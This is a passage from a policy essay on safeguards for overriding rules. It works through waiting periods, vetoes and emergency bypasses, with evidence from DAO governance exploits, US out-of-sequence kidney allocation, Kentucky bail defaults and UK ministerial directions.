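Neither arrangement helps if reviewers everywhere feel that refusing a colleague's patient is unkind. If that feeling raises each reviewer's chance of approving a bad request from 0.3 to 0.5, the request will pass 19% of the time under the four-vote rule and 50% under the three-vote rule. The institution could reserve some panel places for qualified people who don't work for an employer that files requests, such as retired transplant doctors. They may know less about current treatment, so they should probably not form a majority.

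Hiding identities and individual votes can make favours and bribes less effective. The adult heart guidelines require the network to remove details identifying the hospital and patient before reviewers see a case. The network also gives the hospital the reviewers' comments but not their individual votes, so a briber cannot easily check whether a reviewer kept a promise unless the result reveals it, as a unanimous vote does. The institution should still keep every vote on file for its auditors. If it assigns cases at random, the auditors can check whether a reviewer approves one hospital's requests far more often than other reviewers do.

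## Waiting periods before an override takes effect

A supermajority panel can still approve an improper override, especially if its members all rely on the same misleading account. A waiting period delays an approved override for a fixed time so that the people it would harm can find out and object. It also makes some bribes pointless. A builder who bribes an official to lift a safety order before Friday's sale gains nothing if the order stays in force until the following week. But honest applicants have to wait too, so the institution needs to choose the length carefully.

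### How long to wait

Let s be the share of approved overrides that are improper, and H the harm each one does if it takes effect. Suppose people catch improper overrides at a constant rate r per day, so that the chance of one surviving T days is e^(−rT). Each day of waiting costs c for a justified override. The expected loss per override is then

L(T) = sH·e^(−rT) + (1 − s)cT.

The best delay is the one at which another day would prevent just as much harm as it costs, or rsH·e^(−rT) = (1 − s)c. Solving for T gives

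T = (1/r) · ln(rsH / ((1 − s)c)).

If the result is negative, even the first day costs more than it saves, and there should be no delay.

Suppose one override in ten is improper (s = 0.1), H is 100, r is 0.5 and c is 1. The best delay is then 3.4 days, which cuts the expected loss from 10 to 4.9. If each day of waiting adds a loss of 20 instead of 1, the best delay is zero, as it is for any daily loss above about 5.6.

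The best delay also depends on how closely people are watching. The other values here are the same as before.

| Rate at which people catch improper overrides (r per day) | Best delay | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 days | 9.9 |
| 0.25 | 4.1 days | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 days | 4.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 days | 1.8 |

If almost nobody reads the notices, waiting only hurts honest applicants, so the institution should find more readers before it lengthens the delay. Slow notices cause a similar problem. If they take two days to arrive, the best delay rises from 3.4 to 5.4 days and the expected loss rises from 4.9 to 6.7. If they take more than about 5.7 days, it is better to have no delay.

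The formula probably understates the benefit, because it holds the share of improper overrides fixed. In the earlier bribery example, an official wanted at least $5,000. After 3.4 days, an improper override has an 18% chance of surviving, so a bribe paid in advance is worthwhile only if the applicant has at least about $28,000 at stake. About 6% of the would-be bribers in that example have that much at stake, compared with the 61% who would pay if there were no delay.

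In other cases the formula gives too long a wait. If the institution can undo an improper override later, for example by recovering a cash payment, H is only the harm done before then.

### Compound's slow repair

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are run by blockchain code, offer unusually clear evidence about delays because their software enforces the wait and records each step in public. People who hold a DAO's digital token vote on proposals, and the software carries out those that pass. Most of these proposals change the code for everyone, so they are closer to amendments than to individual overrides, but they raise much the same question of timing.

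Compound is a lending service that rewards its users with a token called COMP. On September 29, 2021, after a change called Proposal 62 took effect, the software began to offer some users far too much COMP. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reported the fault that night. The company that built Compound had handed control to a process of review, voting and a *timelock*, software that holds an approved change for a set time. According to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, the timelock was meant to stop anyone from rushing harmful code through, but because of it a repair would take at least seven days. NewsBTC quotes the founder, Robert Leshner, as saying that nobody could switch off the payments in the meantime.

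The fault exposed about 490,000 COMP, worth some $150 million. By October 3, users had taken 354,000 and returned 117,000, leaving a net loss of about $74 million, according to CoinMarketCap. The repair took effect on October 8. Compound records the vote as 1,037,107 to 0, so there were no opposing voters for the waiting period to protect.

Proposal 62 had gone through the same process without anyone catching its error, so the delay failed to stop a bad change and then held up the repair. A shorter delay for every change would have let the repair take effect sooner, but given people less time to catch a malicious proposal.

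A better remedy is to separate the power to pause payments from the power to change them, so that officials can pause a payment at once but must wait before they redirect it. A wrongful pause does much less harm than a wrongful change, since users eventually get their rewards. If H in the first example were 5 instead of 100, the best delay would be zero.

### Beanstalk and Tornado Cash

Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency designed to hold a steady value, had an emergency procedure for changing its code. According to the security firm Halborn, the procedure required two-thirds of the votes and a wait of at least 24 hours after the proposal. In April 2022, an attacker filed harmful proposals, waited, and then briefly borrowed enough voting power to approve them. They took effect at once and emptied Beanstalk's funds. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) puts the theft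 at about $77 million of users' assets. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* estimates the total loss at $182 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million.

According to The Paypers, the project's leaders blamed the theft on Beanstalk's way of counting votes, which did not guard against borrowed tokens. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) also identifies the lack of an effective timelock after the vote. Both criticisms are fair, because a high threshold is little use against someone who can borrow the votes, and Beanstalk's 24-hour wait came before the proposals had enough support to pass, when they were easy to ignore. Once they had the votes, nobody had time to respond. The developers shut down voting and paused the system soon after the theft, so they probably could have prevented it with a day's warning between approval and effect.

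In May 2023, an attacker gained complete control of the governance of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the source of cryptocurrency payments. The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) reports that token holders passed a proposal that granted this control. The proposer had presented it as similar to one they had already approved. Haig's *Hackers Steal $1M From Tornado Cash, Then Propose to Fix Governance Takeover* reports that the harmful code went undetected. The attacker took more than $1 million and then offered to hand back control, which the voters accepted by an overwhelming majority. Fortune (2023) describes this as a suspicious turn of events.

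Careless voting was part of the problem, but Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* explains that the attacker also replaced part of the code after the vote, so the software did something the voters had not approved. A careful reader might have noticed beforehand that the code could be replaced. But a waiting period alone would not have helped, because it would also have given the attacker more time to replace it. An institution should fix the exact terms of an override when it approves them, and restart the wait if anyone edits them.

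Someone must also be able to cancel a harmful change during the wait. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) makes this point about timelocks, which by themselves only postpone the harm. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) examines ten attacks in which someone acquired enough tokens to try to take over an organisation. Five failed, and in all five a trusted party could veto proposals or refuse to certify them. In one of the five successful attacks, on Yuan Finance, someone had a veto but did not use it.

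These figures suggest that a veto helps, but there are only ten cases, and organisations with a veto may differ in other ways. The sample also leaves out any attacks that a veto deterred.

### Arbitrum's fast and slow paths

Arbitrum runs networks that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. After Arbitrum's token holders approve a major change, *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* requires an eight-day wait, then a message to Ethereum that usually takes at least a week to become final, and then another three-day wait. The purpose is to let users who object withdraw their money before the change takes effect.

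An elected Security Council of 12 members can skip both the token-holder vote and the waiting period in a security emergency. Nine members must agree, and the council must later publish a report explaining what it did and why. The council can also make routine changes without a vote, but these must go through the same waiting periods as major changes.

Routine changes once needed only seven of the council's 12 votes, fewer than the fast path required. A proposal described by ChainSecurity raised the routine threshold to nine. According to Tally, the aim was to meet a standard set by L2BEAT, a group that assesses such networks. The change made it harder for a few members to push through a routine change, but it also removed one reason to choose the slow path. Members who can gather nine votes can now use either path, and only the rule reserving the fast path for true emergencies stops them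 from using it for routine changes. The council still uses the slow path, and in December 2025 it sent a routine replacement of one member's signing key through it, according to *Non-emergency action to facilitate key rotation of Security Council* (2025).

The council used its emergency power at least five times between October 2025 and October 2026. The first time, it corrected a software setting about two hours after learning of a fault (*Security Council Emergency Action*, 2025), and 11 of the 12 members were available to help. As on the liver board, the high threshold did not prevent a quick decision.

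In May 2026, the council took almost three days to repair a flaw in Arbitrum's timelock that would have let anyone block the organisation's major decisions. The council's notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), points out that any attempt to exploit the flaw would have spent seven days in a queue, where the council could have stopped it. On October 2, 2026, the council blocked new programs of a type called Stylus because it feared AI-assisted attacks, but left existing ones running, according to a Korean news report by 채 (2026), *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동*.

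The other two uses were overrides in the strict sense. Normally only the holder of an account's key can move its money. In April 2026, the council moved 30,766 ether, Ethereum's currency, out of a thief's account without the key and froze it. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* reports that the theft totaled $292 million. A wait would have given the thief time to move the money. But some members were uneasy about the precedent and asked for published criteria for using the power, in the discussion below the council's April notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026).

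Only a token-holder vote could release the money, and Goverland estimates that the process takes about 49 days. During that time, people who had won court judgments against North Korea claimed the frozen money. Their lawyer, Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, posted a notice forbidding the organisation to transfer anything in which North Korea had an interest. A court then allowed a vote to move the money to a company, Aave LLC, on condition that the money stayed frozen while the court considered the claims. Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) amended the release proposal to comply.

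The slow process therefore gave outsiders a chance to be heard before the money was transferred, whether or not their claim was sound. It also gave people time to check the details. In the forum discussion, *[Constitutional] AIP*, one member noticed that the proposed transfer was 0.05 ether smaller than the amount in the text. The difference was a transaction fee of about $100, on a transfer of about $65 million. But the theft victims were waiting for their money, and another contributor to *[Constitutional] AIP* acknowledged that some of their costs were growing daily.

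The council froze more stolen money in October 2026, this time from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. By December 2, a vote to return it had reached the required turnout, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close two days later, and if the proposal passed, the return would have to wait at least another 18 days. In both cases, the council could freeze the money at once because it was only holding it, while the decision about who should receive it had to wait.

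### Limits for public agencies

Arbitrum's users can protect themselves during a delay by withdrawing their money. A prisoner, a patient or a tenant usually can't leave, so a public agency must give people a right to object and make someone responsible for answering their objections.

Public agencies also have fewer people watching. DAO members often have a lot of money at stake, and they can read a pending change for themselves. Neither is usually true of people on a housing list. A waiting period is useless in the earlier example if r is as low as 0.05.

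A DAO's software will not carry out a change before the timelock ends, but a clerk can backdate an approval, as the manager at Roxse Homes backdated applications. An agency can reduce this risk by having its payment or allocation system automatically record when each approval is given and block any action until the waiting period ends. The people who run the system could still change its clock or records. Even in a DAO, the delay may not apply to administrators. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* attributes a 2025 attack on UPCX, a payments platform, partly to the lack of any delay on changes made with administrative control.

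Waiting can also do harm that money cannot repair. If a judge wants to release a defendant whom the rule would detain, each day of delay is another day in jail. A donated organ can become unusable if the decision is delayed by hours. Waiting periods are much better suited to decisions about housing places, licences and large payments, provided the applicant can manage in the meantime.

The DAO cases provide little evidence about how often public officials grant improper overrides. The attackers were mostly outsiders who gained voting power, whereas an agency faces more risk from its own staff and the people who bribe them. An agency should estimate s, r and c from its own cases, perhaps by auditing a random sample of overrides and recording how long it took anyone to notice the improper ones.

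### Where to put the delay and who can stop the clock

The waiting period should come after an override is approved and before it takes effect. Most people have little reason to study a request before approval, since it may fail, and once the override takes effect, it may be too late to undo it. The order is wrong for heart transplant exceptions, because patients hold the higher status while reviewers are still deciding.

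The institution should notify the office that applied the rule and anyone the override would move down the list. It should also pay an independent auditor to read every notice, so that detecting improper overrides does not depend only on the people affected. To protect privacy and still be useful, a notice could tell a family that an unnamed applicant will move from ninth place to first because of a threat to her safety, and explain how to object by Thursday.

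Sometimes a public notice would be dangerous. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* concerns flaws that could have halted Arbitrum's networks. The council kept the flaws secret until it had repaired them. In such cases, the institution can tell the auditor in confidence and inform everyone else afterwards.

Anyone who receives a notice should be able to object, but only someone independent of the people who approved the override should be able to pause the countdown to it taking effect. If every objector could do so, rivals could delay any override they disliked. ENS, which runs a naming system for Ethereum, has a council that can cancel a harmful proposal after the vote but cannot propose or amend one. Bribing such a council could block a good change but could not get a bad one approved.

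Even a power that can only cancel proposals is dangerous if it never expires. ENS warns that someone who took control of the whole council could cancel every proposal, including any proposal to remove the council's power. To limit this risk, anyone can remove the power after two years. An agency could similarly set a fixed term for the official who can halt a pending override, and let a higher body replace her sooner.

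Each stop also needs a time limit. In the first example, a 3.4-day delay remains worthwhile only if objections lengthen the wait for a justified override by less than about 5.7 days on average. With a five-day limit, the delay would do slightly more good than harm even if every justified override drew an objection. The official should use those days to check the disputed facts, then either cancel the override with written reasons or let it proceed. If she does neither, the override should take effect and the objection should go to the auditor, so that she gains nothing by stalling.

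## Emergency bypass with review afterwards

A waiting period is unworkable for a donated kidney, which deteriorates by the hour once removed. If one hospital after another declines it, the staff offering it may have to abandon the ranking or lose the kidney. An emergency bypass lets them act at once and justify the decision afterwards. US organ procurement organisations came to rely on bypasses so heavily that more than a fifth of kidney transplants from deceased donors in 2024 were out of sequence. The reviews that followed did little to stop the practice.

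### How a kidney leaves the ranking

The United States has 55 procurement organisations, non-profits that recover organs and offer them to transplant hospitals. Their staff work down the match run, and each hospital accepts or declines on its patient's behalf. The process can take many hours. According to *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers*, a quarter of transplanted kidneys are placed only after offers to at least 73 candidates, and some hospitals receive up to 700 offers a month. In 2023, a record 27.9% of recovered kidneys went unused.

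Hospitals have reason to be cautious. The American Society of Nephrology points out that most transplant programmes have one-year survival rates above 90%, so even a small drop can affect a programme's standing with the network. Procurement organisations face the opposite pressure, because regulators hold them accountable for how many of the organs they recover reach a patient. This pressure may grow. Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* reports that a Florida judge has let a federal rule for removing weak procurement organisations go ahead. A 2021 reform also complicated offers by replacing regional boundaries with a circle of 250 nautical miles, which brought in more distant hospitals.

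When staff stop following the ranking, they call a hospital they expect to accept the kidney. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) explains that this hospital can give the kidney to any of its patients, whatever their rank. A bypass therefore involves two discretionary choices, the organisation's choice of hospital and the hospital's choice of patient. Other hospitals may never learn that a kidney was available. Hospitals also choose patients out of sequence on their own initiative, a practice called list diving. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* notes that the network does not track whether these choices were clinically necessary.

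Federal policy gives procurement organisations no power to do this. HRSA's *Staying Compliant* tells them to follow the match run unless the network has approved a variance, and the network has approved none for expedited placement. According to HRSA (2025), hospitals that use their own power to redirect an organ must justify each case and cannot rely on a general wish to avoid waste.

Staff do record their bypasses, using code 861 for an operational reason, 862 for donor medical urgency, 863 or 887 for expedited placement, and 799 for "other", with a typed explanation. In the match runs from 2020 to 2024 that Yu and colleagues studied, code 863 appears on about 13.8 million skipped offers and code 862 on fewer than 4,000. These figures count skipped offers, not kidneys, and one kidney can account for thousands of them. An auditor who finds code 863 learns only that staff wanted to place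 the kidney quickly, not why they had to.

### How fast bypasses grew

*AOOS Workgroup Update* (Wilkerson, 2025) reports that out-of-sequence allocation across all organs rose from about 1% in 2019 to about 18% in 2024. For kidneys, an earlier count found 342 out-of-sequence transplants in 2020 (2%) and 2,927 in 2023 (16%). Yu and colleagues count 328 and 3,489 for the same years, and 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6% of deceased-donor transplants.

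The counts differ because researchers must infer a bypass from the codes. Yu and colleagues count a kidney as bypassed if code 861, 862 or 863 appears above the recipient on the match run, or if code 799 appears there with a typed note such as "expedited" or "open offer". The second rule probably explains much of their higher figure for 2023. He, Thomas and Reed (2026), in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, used all five codes and found 4,589 bypassed kidneys in the year to October 2024, almost the same number as Yu and colleagues found for 2024. Their percentage is lower, at 20.2%, because they divided by about 22,800 transplants, while Yu and colleagues divided by about 20,300.

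The last two columns of this table, from Yu and colleagues, cover only donors with one kidney placed in sequence and the other out of sequence.

| Year | Kidneys placed out of sequence | Median position at which staff left the ranking | Median number of hospitals offered the kidney by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 328 | 393 | 14 |
| 2021 | 789 | 66 | 13 |
| 2022 | 2,089 | 46 | 13 |
| 2023 | 3,489 | 27 | 10 |
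| 2024 | 4,595 | 28 | 10 |

For all bypassed kidneys, the median position fell from 466 to 29. These falls exaggerate how much sooner staff left the ranking. Most of the drop came in 2021, but staff still approached about 13 hospitals before leaving the ranking that year, almost as many as in 2020. The 2021 reform probably placed patients from more hospitals near the top of each list, so 66 patients could come from about as many hospitals as 393 had before. The later decline from 13 hospitals to ten is a better measure of how staff behaviour changed.

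### Who gained and who was passed over

Yu and colleagues compared the two kidneys in 4,313 such pairs. Because both came from the same donor, the donor's age and general health cannot explain why staff followed the ranking for only one.

| Recipients | Kidney placed in sequence | Kidney placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median position on the match run | 9 | 462 |
| Median time on dialysis, if any | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
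| Received a transplant before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| College degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Female | 43.1% | 33.9% |

Some of these gaps would arise even if staff and hospitals favoured nobody. The ranking depends mainly on waiting time, so patients further down have usually spent less time on dialysis. People who join the list before they need dialysis may also be more likely to have private insurance. But patients who had waited longer still bore the burden, and letting hospitals choose did not clearly improve results. Recipients of the bypassed kidneys had a slightly lower death rate (hazard ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.08), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

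### Emergency or convenience

A New York Times investigation, republished by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), describes a kidney that went to a man 3,557 places below the patient at the top of the list. The newspaper found that organisations often skipped patients to save time and money and to steer organs to favoured hospitals, according to an extract quoted by aritang in *Good news for the weekend?*. HRSA's February 2025 letter reports that some members of the network's own compliance committee were also troubled by how many organs one organisation had sent out of sequence to a local hospital with which the organisation's chief executive had business ties.

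The pairs also give reason to doubt the claim that staff were hurrying to save kidneys. If staff wanted to find a willing hospital fast, the obvious choice was the one that had just accepted the donor's other kidney. In 2024, only about 15% of the second kidneys went there. The bypassed kidneys travelled further and spent a median of 24.1 hours in cold storage, compared with 19.4 hours for the others.

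Some of this has innocent explanations. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital may not want to take the same risk twice, and that their data omit injuries and abnormalities affecting only one kidney. About 58% of the bypassed kidneys were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and can be harder to implant, so surgeons' preferences probably played some part. The extra hours in storage may also have led to a bypass rather than resulted from it. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* warns that kidneys leave the sequence for many reasons.

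The stronger evidence that bypasses were used for convenience comes from kidneys that were unlikely to go to waste. The network gives each kidney a risk score from 0% to 100%, with higher scores for organs likely to fail sooner. In the data from He and colleagues for the year to October 2024, almost a fifth of bypassed kidneys scored below 35%, a range in which hospitals used about 95% of recovered kidneys. A few of these bypassed kidneys may have had hidden damage, but it is hard to believe that more than 850 of them needed an emergency procedure. A faster route is much easier to defend for kidneys scoring above 85%, because hospitals used only about 30% of them.

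### Whether bypasses saved kidneys

HRSA argues that they did not, because the share of organs going unused rose along with bypasses, and organisations that bypass more patients also leave more organs unused. Neither comparison settles the matter. In its reply to the directive, OPTN cites research showing that the heaviest users of bypasses handle more lower-quality kidneys, which would raise both their bypass rates and their share of unused organs.

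The decline in bypasses since 2024 offers another test. He and colleagues found that in the year to October 2025, bypasses fell to 16.8% of kidney transplants, while the share of recovered adult kidneys that hospitals used rose from 69.7% to 72.0%. However, organisations recovered 1,191 fewer of these kidneys and hospitals transplanted 155 fewer. If organisations stopped recovering kidneys that hospitals were unlikely to use, the share used would rise without more patients receiving one. The network had also changed the risk score at the start of that year, which moved many kidneys into a better category.

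These figures therefore cannot show that fewer bypasses reduced waste, but they give no sign that waste increased. Bypasses also declined mainly where they were hardest to justify. They became less common in every group of kidneys with scores up to 85%, but the rate stayed at about 30% among the riskiest. One would expect this pattern if scrutiny discouraged unnecessary bypasses and left most necessary ones alone.

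### From case reviews to a public dashboard

The network's compliance committee was already responsible for reviewing every bypass after the fact, and the contractor's staff often asked organisations for more information. HRSA's *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review* concludes that these monthly reviews did not lead to meaningful action. Organisations have little reason to change if they expect questions but no consequences.

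Poor records further weakened the reviews. "Other, specify" codes appeared on about 10% of match runs at the start of 2021 and more than 30% a year later, according to HRSA (2025). *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation* concluded that such practices hid bypasses between 2021 and 2023. But using such a code does not prove concealment. OPTN gives the example of staff who rerun a match and use code 799 for patients whose hospitals have already refused the organ.

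On February 21, 2025, HRSA directed the network to audit these codes, revise them, define what counts as an offer and propose a way to show patients how often they had been skipped. It noted that the network had updated its refusal codes only twice in 25 years, and that staff appeared to be making organ offers by text message and personal phone, where auditors could not see them. The network's plan allowed 14 to 19 months just to revise the codes and train people to use them. HRSA (2025) replied in May that the plan lacked urgency.

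HRSA had by then ordered a shared definition, which a working group drew up within weeks. The definition covers improper offers and acceptances as well as transplants, and identifies them by the five codes. Including code 799 makes bypasses harder to hide, but probably also brings in some routine entries. HRSA also told the compliance committee to look for patterns across each organisation's cases instead of reviewing every case, and to send notices to the heaviest users.

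In August 2025, the government launched a public dashboard that shows out-of-sequence allocation by organisation and period (HRSA's *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool*). Monthly compliance reports, which are not public, add detail that could expose favouritism. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* describes an invented organisation whose most favoured hospital receives 6.4% of the organs allocated out of sequence but 2.7% of all organs. Such a gap is a reason to investigate, although a hospital that accepts difficult organs would produce the same pattern.

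Bypasses have since become much less common. *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 15.2% of allocations across all organs were out of sequence in June 2025. In January 2026, The New York Times put the rate in recent months at about 9% of transplants, down from nearly 20% in 2024. OPTN (2026), a board summary from April, confirms the decline but gives no figure.

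Part of the fall may reflect changes in what staff record. Yu and colleagues describe "ranked open offers", in which hospitals enter refusals for the skipped patients, so the match run shows no bypass. OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) adds that organisations have 30 days to enter their bypasses and that an out-of-sequence offer made by telephone may go unrecorded. Auditors should compare a sample of match runs with phone logs before accepting the 9% figure as a true measure of behaviour.

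### Triggers fixed in advance

A network that recognises the need for speed can define when a faster procedure begins, so that staff no longer decide for themselves that a kidney is hard to place. In May 2025, the kidney committee discussed such a trigger (OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025)). Staff would first have to get an answer for every patient in certain priority groups. They could then start expedited placement if the kidney had been in cold storage for six hours, or if at least two of the following were true:

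- The donor was 60 or older.
- The donor had had high blood pressure for more than five years.
- The donor had had diabetes for more than five years.
- The donation followed circulatory death, meaning that the donor's heart had stopped.
- A biopsy showed scarring of more than 10% of the filtering units in both kidneys.

An outsider can check all of these facts, but the trigger is easy to meet. The kidneys of a 60-year-old with long-standing high blood pressure would qualify before any hospital outside the priority groups had declined them. Six hours may also be too short. Even the kidneys that Yu and colleagues classed as in sequence spent a median of 19.4 hours in storage, although that figure includes transport and preparation for surgery.

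The faster procedure can still follow the ranking. In January 2026, the board discussed letting several hospitals consider a kidney at the same time while still using the match run to make the final choice (OPTN (2026)). Suppose ten hospitals each need an hour to answer and each has a 20% chance of accepting. Asking them in turn takes about four and a half hours on average and ten at worst. Asking all ten at once takes one hour, and the kidney goes to the same patient, the highest-ranked one whose hospital accepts. Either way, there is an 89% chance that at least one hospital accepts.

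This method requires all ten hospitals to assess every kidney, so the network should reserve it for organs at real risk. The network must also name a patient in each offer, because HRSA's directive forbids offers addressed to a hospital as a whole. By April 2026 the workgroup had drafted criteria for expedited kidneys, but several parts of its wider programme were still in development or on hold.

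Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in eight European countries, has long used rescue allocation. For a kidney, this generally begins once five hospitals have refused it because of its quality or the donor, or when further delay threatens its loss. In about three-quarters of the 2024 pairs, US staff had already offered the kidney to six or more hospitals before leaving the ranking. Many US bypasses might therefore have met a five-hospital test, but only if the hospitals had refused because of the kidney. Yu and colleagues found that when staff left the ranking before position 100, a larger share of refusals concerned the intended patient, who might have been unfit for surgery that day. Staff can infer little from such a refusal about whether the next hospital will accept. Eurotransplant's second ground, the threat of loss, still relies on judgement and needs the same scrutiny as a US bypass.

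Another option is to change the ordinary ranking so that fewer kidneys need rescuing. *Fixing a Mismatch* proposes giving nearby older patients priority for older kidneys, as Eurotransplant does in its programme for senior patients. Surgeons could then transplant these kidneys locally without breaking the sequence. The new ranking would change who receives older kidneys in every case, so the network should adopt it openly as an amendment to the rule.

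### Rules for an emergency bypass

The trigger should depend on facts that the people using the bypass cannot easily create. A time limit alone is too easy to manipulate, because staff who want to depart from the ranking can make offers slowly until six hours have passed. This tactic is harder to use and easier to detect if the bypass also requires refusals from a minimum number of hospitals and the system automatically records when staff sent each offer. If time runs out before enough hospitals have answered, staff could still go ahead, but a reviewer should always examine those cases.

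The institution should also decide in advance who comes next in a bypass. Organ Donation Alliance's *Advancements in Action* describes a procurement organisation that scores hospitals twice a year on their willingness to take hard-to-place kidneys, with an adjustment for geography. A list ranked this way can save as much time as calling a favoured hospital, and it leaves staff less to sell. Suppose a kidney is worth $20,000 to a corrupt hospital that is fifth on the list, and each of the four hospitals above it has a 40% chance of accepting. The corrupt hospital will get the kidney only about 13% of the time, so a bypass is worth about $2,600 to it, less than the $5,000 an official would want in the earlier bribery example. The hospital that receives the kidney must then offer it to its highest-ranked suitable patient, or the favouritism will move to the hospital's choice of patient.

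A fixed list still needs a strict trigger, because the hospital at the top gains from every bypass and so has reason to encourage more of them. Rotating the top places among hospitals with similar records would weaken that incentive.

Staff should record the trigger and their reasons before they know whether the kidney will be transplanted. Thirty days is far too long, since by then they can shape the explanation to fit the result. Someone outside the organisation should check within a few days that the trigger was met and that staff followed the list. At half an hour each, reviews of the 4,595 kidneys bypassed in 2024 would have taken only about 2,300 hours, less than a year's work for two full-time reviewers. The network could also keep analysing patterns, because favouritism towards one hospital may not be visible in any single case.

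The reviewer should not treat a successful transplant as proof that the bypass was necessary, because the next patient in the ranking might have done equally well. She also should not penalise staff who followed the procedure if the kidney later fails, or they will let risky kidneys go to waste to protect themselves. Nobody can return a transplanted kidney to the patient who was passed over, so the organisation must bear the consequences of misuse. An organisation that repeatedly fails review could be required to get approval by phone from an independent duty officer before each further bypass.

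Finally, the institution should set a limit on bypasses and be required to reconsider the rule when they exceed it. It should still allow further bypasses, since the next one might save a kidney. If the national limit had been 5%, the network would have exceeded it in 2022, when bypasses reached about 11% of an average year's kidney transplants, and would have had to revise its procedure more than two years before the federal directive. For a single organisation, exceeding the same limit should lead only to an audit, because one that places 100 kidneys a year and truly needs to bypass 4% of the time would still exceed 5% by chance in about one year out of five.

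Any new procedure needs its own test. OPTN's trial protocol, *Accelerated placement of hard to place kidneys*, would compare the number and share of kidneys transplanted before and during the trial, and would end the trial if use fell or if transplanted kidneys failed early at an unexpected rate. OPTN should also track how much longer the skipped patients wait, since measuring only what happens to the kidneys would miss the harm to those patients.

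## Publishing and auditing every override

Researchers could count bypassed kidneys because staff had to enter a code for each skipped offer, but they could learn little about the reason from a free-text code such as "other". Institutions that promise transparency may mean any of four things: recording that an override happened, recording why, publishing it with the name of the person who decided it, or having someone check it. They often do one or two of these and assume the rest will follow. But a complete record doesn't deter anyone if no one reads it, and if no one tests the reasons officials must publish, they may only learn to write reasons that sound acceptable.

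### Reasons for departing from Kentucky's bail default

Courts in Kentucky have used risk scores for defendants awaiting trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. Judges could ignore the scores until June 2011, when a new law required judges to consider them. According to Albright's 2019 talk, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, the law also made a bond that required no money the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, and judges who wanted something stricter had to give a reason.

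Over the next few months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson cited in The Intercept (2020). The Intercept reports that more than half of this rise had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

The law had a much smaller effect on how many people got out of jail. The release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose only from 63% to 67%, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). The effect was smaller because many of the people who no longer had to post bail would probably have paid it and gone home anyway. According to the same report, the release rate would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the default, but this is an upper limit because it would mean releasing every one of these defendants. The median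 judge released only 37% of them without cash bail, overriding the default in nearly two-thirds of cases.

These figures can't isolate the effect of the duty to give reasons, because it began at the same time as the default. But the duty did not keep overrides rare. A judge can call almost any defendant a danger to the public, and an auditor has no way to prove her wrong. A reason is much easier to check if it names a specific fact that the score does not already count, such as a threat the defendant sent to a witness last week.

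Albright compared many cases and found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. The Intercept's report describes this gap among people with moderate scores. Each decision might look sensible by itself, and judges may have known relevant facts that the score left out, so the gap is a good reason to investigate but does not prove that any one decision was biased. Nobody could have found it if the courts had kept only the judges' reasons, however good, and thrown away the scores.

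### Written directions from British ministers

Each UK government department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends public money. The officer checks that a significant plan has legal and parliamentary authority, meets standards of proper conduct, gives value for money and is feasible. If the plan fails one of these tests and the minister still wants to go ahead, the officer must ask for a written order, called a *ministerial direction*, which makes the minister accountable for the decision. Ministerial directions override an official's judgement rather than a formula, but they are one of the few kinds of override with public counts going back decades.

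The government has published directions since 2011 unless a matter must stay confidential, according to its official list, *Ministerial Directions*. In the table below, the figures for the 1990s are the Treasury's, from Hansard (2000). Those for 2018 to 2020 are from Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021). The zeros for 2011 to 2014 are from the official list and cover only published directions.

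| Years | Directions in each year |
|---|---|
| 1990 to 1994 | 1, 2, 4, 1, 0 |
| 1995 to 1999 | 5, 0, 2, 5, 5 |
| 2011 to 2014 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2018 to 2020 | 7, 5, 19 |

The earliest figures are probably too low, because until December 1994 departments did not have to tell the Treasury about value-for-money directions (Hansard, 1999). An older Civil Service World article, based on details of 54 directions over two decades, gives a total of five for 1992, compared with the Treasury's four.

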